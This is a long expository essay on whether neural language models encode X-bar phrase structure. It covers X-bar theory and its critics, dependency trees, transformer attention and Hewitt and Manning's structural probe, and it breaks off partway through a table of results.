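# X-bar structure in the learned representations of neural language models

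## What is the X-bar schema, and what in a language model could be compared with it?

X-bar theory is the linguistic theory that noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases all share one structure. Each has a head, the word that determines the category of the phrase, and the other parts of the phrase join the head in a fixed sequence. The "X" stands for any category of word. The "bar" marks a unit larger than the word but smaller than the full phrase. Linguists once drew it as a line over the X, but now mostly write X'.

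Neural language models learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, and they write grammatical sentences without being given rules of grammar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of such models and concluded that the models encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge. That conclusion does not settle whether the knowledge has the structure that X-bar theory describes, because a model could encode which words belong together without encoding which of them is the head or the order in which the others combine with it.

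### From separate rules to one schema

Generative grammarians of the 1950s and 1960s described phrases with phrase structure rules. The rule NP → Det N PP, for instance, means that a noun phrase (NP) can consist of a determiner such as "the", a noun and a prepositional phrase (PP). Every category had its own rules, and the notation put no limit on what a rule could contain. eCampusOntario's textbook section *Trees* gives the example NP → V (Adj) PP, which the notation allows even though it describes a noun phrase without a noun.

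Separate rules also hide similarities between categories. For example, "Anne criticized her boyfriend" and "Anne's criticism of her boyfriend" have matching parts in matching relations. *The Origin and Rationale of X-bar Syntax* (Jacobsen, 1993) takes this example from the debate of the time. If verb phrases and noun phrases have separate rules, the grammar does not explain why the two match.

The older trees were also flat. The rule NP → Det N PP places "the", "professor" and "of Russian" side by side under a single node, with no separate node for "professor of Russian". Jacobsen points out that this phrase behaves as a unit, since speakers can coordinate it ("the professor of Russian and dean of the faculty") and use it without the determiner ("He is professor of Russian").

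Grouping also affects meaning. "I saw a man with binoculars" can mean that the speaker looked through binoculars or that the man had them. Both readings have the same words in the same order and differ only in what "with binoculars" is grouped with. A grammar whose only relevant rule is VP → V NP PP always attaches "with binoculars" to the verb phrase, so it cannot produce the second reading. A grammarian can add a rule for noun phrases, and more rules for longer phrases, but the added rules have nothing in common.

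X-bar theory puts three rules in place of these lists:

```
XP → (specifier)  X'
X' → X'  adjunct
X' → X   (complement)
```

Brackets mark optional parts, and specifiers, adjuncts and complements are normally full phrases themselves. The complement joins the head first, forming an X'. An adjunct, which is always optional, joins an X' and yields another X', so the middle rule can apply repeatedly. The specifier joins last and closes the phrase. The theory fixes this sequence but not left-to-right order. English verbs precede their complements while Japanese verbs follow theirs, and Jacobsen therefore states the universal version of the rules without specifying order. Order also varies within English, where some adjuncts come before the head, as "long" does in "long hair".

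The binoculars sentence gets both its readings from the adjunct rule, without a special rule. The adjunct rule applies to the V' "saw a man" in one reading and to the N' "man" in the other.

### One phrase, step by step

"The student of physics with long hair" uses all three rules. Its head is the noun "student", an N at bar level zero. The complement, "of physics", names what the student studies, and only a fairly small set of nouns (student, professor, textbook) takes a phrase of that kind. Head and complement together form an N', at bar level one. "With long hair" is an adjunct. It could describe almost anyone, and it combines with the N' "student of physics" to form a larger N'. The specifier, "the", then completes the NP at bar level two. At each step the category of "student" passes up to the new unit, a process linguists call projection, so the whole is a noun phrase even though it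 contains two prepositions and an adjective.

```
NP
├── the                          specifier
└── N'
    ├── N'
    │   ├── N: student           head
    │   └── PP: of physics       complement
    └── PP: with long hair       adjunct
```

This is a constituency tree, in which the inner nodes are phrases and the leaves are words. The drawing leaves out the inside of the two PPs, which repeats the same plan. In "of physics", "of" is the head and "physics" is its complement.

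In the tree, the complement joins the noun first, so an adjunct should not come between them, and "the student with long hair of physics" is indeed odd. *A Syntactic Study of One Pronominalization* (Yanagida, 2018) cites an older pair of examples from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, in which English speakers accept "the king of England from France" but reject "the king from France of England".

The best-known argument for the intermediate level comes from the word "one". After mentioning a student of physics with short hair, a speaker can say "the one with long hair", where "one" means "student of physics". According to the standard account, nobody can say "the one of physics" to mean "the student of physics". Both facts follow if "one" replaces an N' and never a bare N, because "student of physics" is an N', while "student", when "of physics" is its complement, is only an N. "One" can also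 replace a larger N'. In Yanagida's example "a sincere student of Physics with long hair and a lazy one", it means "student of Physics with long hair".

The phrase "do so" provides parallel evidence for verb phrases. Jacobsen's example is "John will study the letter in the office this afternoon". If the sentence continues "and Mary will do so in the kitchen this evening", "do so" means "study the letter". If it continues "and Mary will do so this evening", "do so" can mean "study the letter in the office". "Do so" can therefore replace the verb and its complement, with or without one adjunct, as the schema predicts.

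The key judgement behind the argument from "one" may be wrong. *Anaphoric one and its implications* (Payne, Pullum and colleagues, 2013) draws on a search of the British National Corpus, 100 million words of British English, for plural "ones of" and for singular "one of" after a determiner and an adjective. After exclusions, the search left 518 genuine cases in which "one" or "ones" has its own of-phrase, such as "an accepted one of wrestling", where "one" means "interpretation". A defender of the test could reply that these of-phrases are adjuncts, but Payne and colleagues argue that any line between the cases is arbitrary, because "interpretation" relates to "interpret" as "student" does to "study". They hold that "the one of physics" is merely dispreferred, because English usually offers a better way to say it, and that the grammar of nouns does not distinguish complements from adjuncts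 at all. *One among many* (Goldberg and Michaelis, 2015) likewise argues that much of the work built on "one" rests on faulty premises.

The objection weakens the claim that bar levels separate complements from adjuncts more than it weakens the claim that phrases have layers. One alternative that Payne and colleagues consider still places the head noun inside progressively larger units, but lets any dependent join at any layer. The objection also leaves the evidence from coordination intact. But testing whether a language model distinguishes "of physics" from "with long hair" means testing for a distinction that some linguists reject, and a model that treats the two alike has not necessarily failed to learn something about English.

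### Origins and the extension to clauses

Zellig Harris described layers inside phrases in 1951, without generalising over categories. Noam Chomsky made that generalisation in "Remarks on Nominalization" (1970), and Jackendoff worked out the system in detail in 1977. At first, the category S, for "sentence", was not part of Chomsky's bar system, and a rule such as S → NP VP has no head, as Kornai and Pullum observe in *The X-bar Theory of Phrase Structure*.

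In the 1980s syntacticians brought clauses under the schema by making tense the head. In "the student will read the letter", the head is "will", its complement is "read the letter" and its specifier is the subject, "the student". The result is a tense phrase (TP), which earlier work calls an inflection phrase (IP). A complementiser, such as "that" in "I think that the student left", heads a larger phrase, the complementiser phrase (CP), and takes the TP as its complement. "The student read the letter" has no separate word for tense, so the theory posits a silent tense head.

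Many syntacticians now treat "the" as the head of a determiner phrase, with the noun phrase as its complement, and Chomsky's later bare phrase structure builds layered phrases without a fixed template. Neither change affects the order in which "of physics" and "with long hair" join "student".

### The same phrase as a dependency tree

Most of the annotated text that researchers use to test language models does not contain X-bar trees. Much of it follows Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme and a shared collection of annotated corpora, or treebanks. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), released in May 2026, contains about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words. A UD tree is a dependency tree, in which the only nodes are words and every word except the topmost is attached to the word that heads it.

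```
student
├── the          det   (determiner)
├── physics      nmod  (nominal modifier)
│   └── of       case  (case marker)
└── hair         nmod  (nominal modifier)
    ├── with     case  (case marker)
    └── long     amod  (adjectival modifier)
```

Both trees make "student" the head of the whole phrase and keep "long" with "hair". A dependency tree also distinguishes the readings of the binoculars sentence, since "binoculars" attaches to "saw" in one and to "man" in the other.

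Universal Dependencies (UD) and X-bar theory treat prepositions differently. In UD, content words are heads and function words depend on them, a principle set out in *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021). So "of" depends on "physics", whereas in X-bar theory "physics" is the complement of "of". SUD, a variant of UD, reverses these links and comes closer to X-bar theory.

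The more important difference is that UD trees have no intermediate level. "Physics" and "hair" both attach directly to "student" with the same label, and the tree doesn't show that "of physics" joined first. UD's designers intended this, because they consider the distinction between arguments and adjuncts too subtle to draw consistently, within one language or across many. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example "the army's complete destruction of the city in a day", where "of the city" and "in a day" receive the same label, although the city is what the army destroyed and the day is only when it did so. A researcher could therefore recover every UD link in a sentence correctly from a language model and still have no evidence about N'.

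### What a transformer computes

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer, a type of neural network, as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Student" is likely to be one token, while a rare name may take several. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that depends only on the token and, in many models, its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. These new vectors are called hidden states.

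Hidden states differ from the starting vectors because they incorporate context. O'Connor's (2025) *Transformers (II)*, lecture slides for a course on language processing, gives two reasons why they must. The subject "the keys" needs the plural verb "are", so predicting the verb requires information about an earlier word. The word "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a financial institution, and only the neighbouring words show which is meant.

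Context enters through attention. Write hᵢ for the current vector of token i. The model applies one learned linear map, Q, to hᵢ and another, K, to the vector hⱼ of each token that i may draw on. The dot product of the two results, divided by a constant, is a score for the pair. A standard function turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to one. With a third learned linear map, V, the output for token i is

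```
Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ
```

This is a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens are. The model adds the output to hᵢ and passes the sum through a small network that processes each token separately. The result is the input to the next layer. A layer usually computes many such averages in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V.

Engineers call each of these parallel units an attention head, and they often call a linear map such as Q a projection. Both terms have unrelated meanings in syntax, where the head is the word that determines the category of a phrase, and projection passes that category up the tree. From here on, "head" alone and "projection" have only their syntactic senses, and the network component is always an "attention head".

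Models differ in which tokens may contribute to the average. Masked models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, and every token can draw on words to its left and right. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT models, learn by predicting the next word, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In Wollowski's course slides, *Transformers* (2025), for example, the third token is compared only with itself and the first two. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of the studies in their review looked only at models that read in both directions and 28% only at left-to-right models, though left-to-right models have dominated the more recent work.

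A decoder-only model processes text from left to right, so its hidden states at "student" are identical in "the student of physics" and "the student with long hair". In both cases, the model computes them from "the student" alone. These states may encode a prediction that a complement will follow, but not whether one does. The model can represent "student of physics" as a finished unit only from the token "physics" onward, whereas a masked model could in principle do so at any token in the sentence.

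### What a probe is

Researchers can look for syntax in a language model by comparing the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. This tests the model's behaviour but doesn't show what produces it. They can also inspect attention weights, to see for instance whether an attention head regularly connects "physics" to "student", or examine the hidden states, usually with a probe.

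A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from a language model's hidden states, while the language model stays frozen. To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher runs annotated sentences through the language model, stores each word's hidden state at some layer with its label (noun, verb, preposition), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. The researcher then tests the classifier on words from new sentences. If it does well, the hidden states at that layer contain information about part of speech in a form that a simple classifier can extract. The same method works for other labels, such as complement or adjunct, and some probes predict how far apart two words are in a syntax tree.

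A good score shows that the information is available to the probe but, as Graichen and colleagues stress, not that the language model uses it. A sufficiently powerful probe may also learn part of the task itself.

### More nodes than words

Part of speech suits a probe well because each word has one part of speech and one hidden state per layer, but X-bar structure has more nodes than words. *Review Handout #1*, a course handout from MIT, explains that the three rules require at least one X' and, on top, an XP above every head, even when the word stands alone. The seven words of "the student of physics with long hair" therefore have fourteen nodes above the bare heads, and the two adjuncts, "with long hair" and "long", add an extra N' each, for a total of sixteen. Leaving out every node that has only one branch still leaves six. Silent heads add more nodes without adding words. Kornai and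 Pullum count at least twelve such nodes for "Birds eat worms" on one analysis of the 1980s, and at least fifteen on a later one that splits the clause into more layers.

A transformer computes a vector for each token at each layer, but it has no separate vectors for phrases. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers, so it produces eighty-four hidden states for seven words of one token each. In the example, the smaller N', the larger N' and the NP all have "student" as their head, so a researcher who wants to find these three units must first decide where to look. One candidate is the vector at "student", though in a decoder-only model that vector cannot depend on any later words. Another is the vector at the last word of each unit, but the larger N' and the NP both end at "hair". The units could also be represented by relations among several vectors, such as the distances between them,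 in which case no single vector would correspond to a node. Each choice assumes something about how a model would store a phrase, so a failed search under one assumption does not rule out the others.

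## What would distinguish X-bar structure from other kinds of tree?

X-bar theory makes several claims about phrases, some of which also hold for other kinds of tree. A tree recovered from a model's hidden states may therefore fit the X-bar schema only because of properties that those other trees share. To rule this out, researchers have to examine each claim separately.

### Six claims in one schema

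1. Words form phrases, and phrases form larger phrases.
2. Every phrase has exactly one head.
3. The head gives the phrase its category.
4. Complement, adjunct and specifier join at different levels, in that order.
5. Noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases follow the same plan.
6. Some heads are silent.

A constituency tree without heads groups words the same way as an X-bar tree. The brackets [the [[student [of physics]] [with [long hair]]]] include every branching unit of the X-bar tree, such as "student of physics". But they don't mark "student" as the head, and a grammar that produces them could just as well label the whole a verb phrase.

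A dependency tree has heads but fewer groups than an X-bar tree. Covington (1994), in *An Empirically Motivated Reinterpretation of Dependency Grammar*, gives the usual definition of a phrase in such a tree: a word together with its dependents, their dependents, and so on down. In the UD tree of the example, this yields "of physics", "with long hair" and the whole phrase. It doesn't yield "student of physics", because "the" and "with long hair" also depend on "student". It doesn't yield "long hair" either, because UD makes "with" depend on "hair". Hudson (2024) traces the contrast between the two kinds of tree to their basic relation, which is part to whole in phrase structure and word to word in dependency structure.

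| Claim | Constituency tree without heads | Dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping into phrases | Yes, including intermediate units | Only a word with everything below it |
| One head per phrase | No | Yes |
| Category from the head | No, labels are independent of the words | Yes, because the head word stands for the phrase |
| Separate levels | Nesting, but no difference between complement and adjunct as such | No |
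| One plan for all categories | No | No |
| Silent heads | Not required | Normally none, since the nodes are words |

A constituency tree with heads and categories added already has half of X-bar theory. The theory also requires levels within each phrase, a common plan for all phrases, and silent heads.

The claim that phrases of different categories share a common plan is separate from the claim that they have levels. UD labels "her boyfriend" an object in "criticized her boyfriend" and a nominal modifier in "criticism of her boyfriend", while X-bar theory treats both phrases as complements. If a model had learned the X-bar plan, it should distinguish complements from adjuncts in the same way in verb phrases and noun phrases. A model could instead distinguish them by unrelated means in each category, in which case it would have levels but no common plan.

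### What the theory excludes

Kornai and Pullum asked whether X-bar theory rules anything out. They restated it as six conditions on phrase structure rules and worked out what a grammar that obeys them can describe. In their notation, N⁰ is the bare noun, N¹ is N', and N² is the next level up.

Lexicality requires every phrasal category to consist of a word category and a bar level, as N¹ does. On its own, this requirement rules out no tree shapes, because a grammarian can relabel sentences as N⁷ and verb phrases as N⁸ without changing the shape of any tree.

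Succession requires a unit at bar level n to directly contain a unit of the same category at level n − 1, so the level counts steps up from the word. This forbids the example phrase, "student of physics with long hair", because it is an N¹ that directly contains another N¹ and a prepositional phrase, but no N⁰. Strict Succession thus rules out the schema's own adjunct rule, X' → X' adjunct. Kornai and Pullum point out that Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot, who defended X-bar theory in 1981 with the evidence from "one", relied on such structures. Their defence was therefore inconsistent with the restriction that linguists cite most often as part of the theory.

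Several grammarians instead adopt Weak Succession, which lets the head daughter have the same bar level as the unit above it or any lower one. An N¹ can then contain another N¹, and an N² can directly contain an N⁰, so a unit's bar level no longer equals the number of steps between it and its head word.

Uniformity requires every category to reach the same top level. Jackendoff set this level at three, and other proposals range from one to six or seven. The choice does not affect which sentences a grammar can generate, because Kornai proved in 1985 that any grammar obeying Lexicality, Succession and Maximality has an equivalent with only levels zero and one. Linguists also apply this condition loosely. Lovestrand and Lowe (2017) note that Lexical-Functional Grammar, which still uses X-bar theory, allows Welsh clauses to lack a specifier and so have one level where other phrases have two.

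Under Maximality, everything that joins a head must be a full phrase. Jackendoff complied by giving the article "the" three levels that never contain anything else. Some words also seem to build no phrase at all. Lowe and Lovestrand, in *Minimal phrase structure*, describe an analysis in which the Swedish particle *ihjäl* ("to death") attaches directly to the verb and takes no complement, adjunct or specifier. English adjectives before a noun are similar, since one can say "a man proud of his son" but not "a proud of his son man".

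Under Centrality, every sentence is a full phrase of one fixed category. If every head is a pronounced word, every sentence must contain a word of that category. Jackendoff chose verbs as this category, but some Russian and Hungarian sentences have an adjective as predicate and no verb.

The last condition, Optionality, is that only heads are obligatory. Kornai and Pullum found that it restricts grammars more than any of the others. For example, it excludes a language in which some number of nouns must always precede the same number of verbs, because a grammar with optional non-heads cannot keep the numbers equal. Linguists routinely violate it. "Lee doesn't have a car" becomes ungrammatical without "a car", which is not the head of the verb phrase. Grammarians usually answer that the requirement comes from the verb "have" and not from the phrase structure rules, but then Optionality can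 no longer be used to choose between competing trees.

### Why silent heads make the schema too easy to satisfy

If every head is a word, the conditions exclude some languages even without Optionality. Take a language with one word category, A, whose only sentence is "A A". One A must be the head and the other must form a full phrase. The grammar therefore needs one rule that lets an A phrase consist of A alone and another that lets it contain a further A phrase. Together these rules also generate "A", "A A A" and every longer string.

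Allowing silent heads removes this limit. Kornai and Pullum prove that if some heads may be silent, then for every context-free grammar there is an X-bar grammar that generates the same sentences. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each rewrite one category regardless of what surrounds it. All the phrase structure rules mentioned so far are of this kind.

The proof is a recipe. Treat every phrasal category of the old grammar as a new category of word, make all words of that category silent, and put one into each phrase as its head. A rule without a noun, NP → V PP, comes out like this:

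```
old rule     NP  →  V  PP

new rules    NP¹ →  NP⁰  V¹  PP¹
             V¹  →  V⁰
             NP⁰ →  (silence)
```

NP¹ now has a head of its own category, and its other parts are full phrases. The string of audible words is unchanged. The new grammar satisfies every condition except Optionality, because V¹ and PP¹ are obligatory.

The theorem concerns sets of sentences, but the recipe works rule by rule, so it can also convert a single tree. It keeps all the branches and adds a silent head under each node. If a node has two branches, the silent head can also go between them, so that the left branch becomes its specifier and the right branch its complement. Syntacticians did something very similar when they made tense the head of the clause, but they had evidence for that head. It is pronounced as "will" in some sentences, which makes it plausible that others contain it unpronounced.

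If a researcher can posit silent heads freely, even a grouping with no linguistic merit that a probe recovers from a language model counts as X-bar structure. The claim that a recovered tree is an X-bar tree therefore has content only if the researcher decides in advance which silent heads to allow and what in the model's behaviour or hidden states would be evidence for each.

Even without silent heads, it takes little for one sentence to have some X-bar tree. The linguist Timothy Stowell proposed in 1981 to drop the separate rules of individual languages and keep only the X-bar principles. Kornai and Pullum show that those principles admit every possible string of word categories. For any string, let each word be a head and let everything after it be its complement:

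```
[long [of [student [the]]]]
```

This string satisfies the schema but is not English. Stowell relied on other parts of the grammar to exclude such strings. The existence of a conforming tree is therefore not evidence of X-bar structure in a language model. The test is whether the model assigns "student of physics with long hair" the particular tree that the theory assigns it, and does the same for other phrases.

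### Heads without bar levels

After finding so little content in the conditions, Kornai and Pullum restated X-bar theory without bar levels. They use a function, h, that takes the label of a phrase to the label of its head daughter. For noun phrases, h(NP) = N' and h(N') = N, while h(N) is undefined because a word has no head inside it. A tree then satisfies X-bar theory if, at every node,

- one daughter has the label that h gives for the node,
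- every other daughter has a label that never belongs to a head, such as NP or PP, and
- the head daughter stands at the left or right edge.

They add Optionality as a further requirement on the whole set of trees: erasing a non-head must always leave another tree in the set.

The definition does not depend on the names of the labels. Noun, Nom and Noun Phrase would work as well as N, N' and NP, and the definition picks out the same trees as the version with numbers. To allow adjuncts, Kornai and Pullum replace the function with a relation, so that N' can label both the head of an NP and the head of another N'.

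On this account, bar levels can be derived from the heads of phrases. A model would only need to mark which part of each unit is the head, and anyone could then recover the level by following the chain of heads down to the noun. The model would not need to store the number one for "student of physics" and two for the full phrase. Failing to find bar levels with a probe therefore does not show that the model lacks headed phrases. The restatement keeps the units themselves, however, so "student of physics" is still a node between the noun and the full phrase.

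### Bare phrase structure

In 1995 Chomsky replaced the X-bar template. Nunes, in *X’-Structure and Minimalism*, explains why using the sentence "Mary loves John". Leaving tense aside, its X-bar tree has nine nodes above three words. Some nodes repeat information already in the words' lexical entries, such as the fact that "Mary" is a noun. Others add no information, namely the N' and NP that the template requires even above a name on its own.

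The empty steps also conflict with a rule about movement. Syntacticians held that full phrases can move to another place in a sentence but intermediate units cannot. In the template, a name is both a full phrase and an intermediate unit, yet names do move. Chomsky also objected to the bar symbols themselves. He proposed that syntax should build sentences only from what is in the words, which does not include bars.

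His replacement is an operation called Merge. It takes two items, forms a set of them, and labels the set with one of the two:

```
Merge(loves, John)  =  {loves, {loves, John}}
```

The label "loves" marks the result as verbal. Merging "Mary" with this set gives a larger object with the same label. An item's level depends on its relations to the rest of the structure. An item taken straight from the lexicon is minimal, a unit that does not label anything larger is a full phrase, and a unit that is neither is intermediate. "John" is both minimal and a full phrase. "Professor of Russian" is a full phrase in "He is professor of Russian" but an intermediate unit in "the professor of Russian", though its internal structure is the same.

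Because Merge always combines two items, no node has just one branch. Leaving out single-branch nodes makes the trees of short sentences much smaller. Lowe and Lovestrand count ten nodes above the words in the X-bar tree that Lexical-Functional Grammar gives "Spot runs", and propose a tree with three. They add that no syntactic process clearly refers to X' as a level of its own. That seems to contradict the standard argument that "one" replaces an N', but part of the conflict is about names. Some analyses attach adjuncts to the full NP and put "the" outside it, so the phrase that "one" replaces is called an NP.

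Adjuncts are a problem however the levels are named. Hornstein and Nunes (2008), in *Adjunction, Labeling, and Bare Phrase Structure*, use the phrase "this student of physics with long hair from France", in which "one" can replace "student of physics", "student of physics with long hair" or "student of physics with long hair from France". The three units behave alike, as expected if adding an adjunct doesn't change a unit's level. But on Chomsky's relational definitions only the largest is a full phrase, because the 2 smaller units project their label to the unit above.

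Chomsky labelled the result of adjunction with a pair, ⟨student, student⟩, where a complement would yield plain "student". Hornstein and Nunes object that units with different labels should differ in where they can occur, and these do not. They suggest that complements and specifiers need a labelled result, while adjuncts can attach without one. If they are right, "of physics" and "with long hair" differ mainly in whether attaching them produces a label, and only secondarily in their height in the tree.

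### Labels apart from structure

In the 1995 system, Merge both builds a unit and determines its category. Bošković's *Introduction* (2015) describes two ways of separating these jobs. Chris Collins in 2002 and Daniel Seely in 2006 argued for trees with no labels, so that Merge(X, Y) is just {X, Y}. Chomsky later adopted this plain form of Merge but kept labelling as a separate step. His *Problems of projection* (2013) recounts that early grammars left composition, word order and projection to phrase structure rules, and he now treats them as separate matters. He thinks labels are necessary because the systems that interpret a sentence must distinguish verbal units from nominal ones.

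The labelling step is a search for the nearest head. In {eat, {the, apples}} the search finds a word, "eat", and a set. A set has no category of its own, so "eat" supplies the label. The search fails when both members are sets, because no single word is nearest. In "I wonder which book John bought", the phrase "which book" joins the clause "John bought", and Chomsky proposes that the two share a feature that marks questions and that this feature becomes the label. In a sequel also called *Problems of projection*, Chomsky (2015) uses the need for labels to explain why some phrases must move.

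The question example departs from the claim that every phrase has exactly one head, and Linn identifies this part of the algorithm as the notable exception to headedness in contemporary theories. In *Labeling, maximality and the head*, Rizzi (2015) observes that the new system needs a way to tell heads from phrases, and proposes one. In *Problems of ‘Problems of Projection’*, Richards (2019) argues that reversing the assumed relation between labelling and search gives an equally coherent theory with the same empirical results.

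Collins and Seely (2020), in *Labeling without Labels*, go further and argue that Chomsky's 2013 system contains no labels. The set braces already show that {eat, {the, apples}} is a phrase. The search finds "verbal" on the verb, and the result is not recorded in the tree.

The older theory suggests that a model with X-bar structure would carry the category of a phrase somewhere beyond the head word, perhaps at the last word of the phrase. If Collins and Seely are right about syntax, a model could instead keep the category at the head and look it up when a later computation requires it. Attention is an obvious way for a transformer to do this, though that alone doesn't show that any model does. A probe that finds no category at the end of the phrase would be evidence against the first arrangement but not the second.

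### How close the result comes to a dependency tree

Without labels and non-branching nodes, a phrase records little more than which word selected which. Jayaseelan (2008), in *Bare Phrase Structure and Specifier-less Syntax*, builds on an analysis without specifiers and places each head directly above its complement instead of beside it, so phrases need neither labels nor separate nodes. Boston, Hale and Kuhlmann (2010), in *Dependency Structures Derived from Minimalist Grammars*, show that the merge steps in a formal version of Chomsky's later syntax yield dependency trees in which every word and its dependents form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. Only movement produces trees in which that stretch is broken. Osborne, Putnam and Gross (2011), in *Bare phrase structure, label-less trees, and specifier-less syntax*, conclude that this line of work is heading towards dependency grammar.

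Merge still builds phrases in layers, which dependency trees lack. Covington's example is "typical French house", which means a house typical of French houses, not merely one that is French and also typical. The meaning follows the grouping [typical [French house]], but a dependency tree attaches both adjectives to "house" and has no unit "French house". Grouping also matters with verbs, since "intentionally knocked twice" can describe two intentional knocks or one intention to knock twice. Covington argues that dependency grammar, as usually understood, is equivalent to an X-bar theory with a single phrasal level and no X' inside X'.

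He proposes a way to rebuild the layers from the links. For each head:

1. Attach the complements under one X'. If there are none, create the X' anyway.
2. Attach the modifiers one at a time, from the nearest outward, and add a new X' for each.
3. Put an XP on top and attach the specifier, if there is one.

The procedure builds an X-bar tree from the word order and a dependency tree whose links distinguish complements, modifiers and specifiers. For "the student of physics with long hair", it produces the exact X-bar tree from "student" and its dependents. The result is ambiguous only when the head has modifiers on both sides, and English has the same ambiguity. In "the long-haired student from Cambridge and one from Oxford", "one" can mean "long-haired student", while in "the long-haired student from Cambridge and a short-haired one", it can mean "student from Cambridge".

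Covington accepts that this makes dependency grammar a notational variant of X-bar theory, and adds that it always was one. A language model that encodes word order, dependency links and the difference between complement and modifier has nearly everything that the X-bar tree contains, even if it never forms a layered representation. If a probe recovers the X-bar tree from that model's hidden states, the probe itself may have carried out something like Covington's three steps. UD links alone would not be enough for those steps, since UD gives "physics" and "hair" the same label.

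Some linguists dispute that layers belong in syntax. In a reply to critics of dependency grammar, Osborne adds a unit, the "colocant", to explain, without phrase structure, the order in which meanings combine. Varaschin and Culicover (2024), in *Flat structure*, keep constituency trees but make them largely flat, and sketch how interpretation could work without the missing layers. If either approach is right, a model could capture the meaning of "typical French house" without representing "French house" as a syntactic unit.

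### Counting the edges

For probes that predict distances between words, the most important differences between theories are those that change these distances. In the X-bar tree of "the student of physics with long hair", with "the" as specifier of the noun phrase, the noun "student" is two edges from its complement "of physics", one up to the smaller N' and one down. The adjunct "with long hair" attaches one level higher, so it is three edges away, and the determiner attaches one level above that, so it is four edges away.

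| From "student" to | X-bar tree | UD tree |
|---|---|---|
| the complement "of physics" | 2 | 1, to "physics" |
| the adjunct "with long hair" | 3 | 1, to "hair" |
| the determiner "the" | 4 | 1 |

SUD links "student" to "of" and "with" instead of "physics" and "hair", but the complement and adjunct are still equally far from "student". Bare phrase structure gives the same path lengths as the X-bar tree for this phrase (2, 3 and 4), because every node on these paths has two branches. If "the" heads the whole phrase, as many syntacticians now think, only the path length for "the" changes.

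These distances are to phrases, but a model has hidden states only for words. From "student" to "physics" the full X-bar tree has six edges, and from "student" to "hair" it has eight. One of the two extra edges comes from the adjunct attaching higher, and the other comes from "long", which adds an N' inside the adjunct. A fair comparison needs phrases of the same shape, such as "student of physics" and "student from Paris".

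For this pair the theories disagree:

```
N'                        N'
├── N: student            ├── N'
└── PP: of physics        │   └── N: student
                          └── PP: from Paris
```

In an X-bar tree, "of physics" is two edges from the noun in "student of physics", while "from Paris" is three edges from the noun in "student from Paris". The extra edge is there because "student" must form an N' by itself before an adjunct can join. Covington's first step creates this N' even when there is no complement. Bare phrase structure has no such node, so its trees for the two phrases have the same shape, with a distance of two in both. UD gives one link in both. If a probe finds equal distances for the two phrases, that counts against the traditional X-bar template but not against layered phrases in general.

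Putting a modifier before the noun gives a contrast that doesn't depend on a non-branching node. Assuming that complements join first, "long-haired student of physics" can only be grouped as [long-haired [student of physics]], which in bare phrase structure puts "long-haired" three edges from "student". "Long-haired student from Cambridge" can also be grouped as [[long-haired student] from Cambridge], where the distance is two. UD has one link between the two words in either phrase. If a model represents the Cambridge phrase with the second grouping, "long-haired" should be closer to "student" there than in the physics phrase.

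Only a bidirectional model could show this difference, because in a decoder-only model the hidden states at "long-haired" and "student" cannot depend on whether "of" or "from" follows.

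## How is a tree read out of a model's hidden states?

Trees and hidden states can be compared by distance. In a tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space, and the distance between two hidden states is the geometric distance between their points. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether these geometric distances can be made to match the tree distances for every pair of words in a sentence.

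*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explanation that accompanies the structural probe paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who was out of food. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef". If the distances between a language model's word vectors exactly matched the distances in the tree, linking the words that are one unit apart would recover the tree.

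### The distance probe

Hidden states also encode word meaning, position and much else, so the raw distances between them need not resemble tree distances. The structural probe therefore applies a linear map, the matrix B, which can shrink or remove directions that are irrelevant to syntax. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words at some layer, the predicted tree distance is

```
‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
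```

The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, applies B to the difference, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. It uses the same B for every word in every sentence and has no other parameters.

Training requires sentences with known trees. Write d(i, j) for the true tree distance and |s| for the number of words in sentence s. Gradient descent then adjusts B to minimise

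```
Σₛ  1/|s|²  Σᵢⱼ  | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |
```

The division by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total.

To read a tree out of a new sentence, the researcher predicts the distance between every pair of words and computes the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop.

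Suppose that B maps the words of "cats chase mice" to points in a plane, with "cats" at (1,0), "chase" at (0,0) and "mice" at (0,1):

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, chase | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, mice | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| cats, mice | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The two shortest links join "cats" to "chase" and "chase" to "mice". They connect all three words, so the procedure stops with the correct tree. The probe's undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links it recovers, is 100%.

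UUAS covers only pairs of words that are directly linked in the tree, so Hewitt and Manning also report Spearman's rank correlation. For each word, it measures how well the probe ranks the other words by their distance from it in the tree. They average the correlation over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

### The scores of 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a slightly older model built from recurrent networks, which pass information along the sentence from word to word. Their trees were Penn Treebank parses of newspaper text, converted to Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD. When a word was split into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

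| Source of the distances | UUAS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
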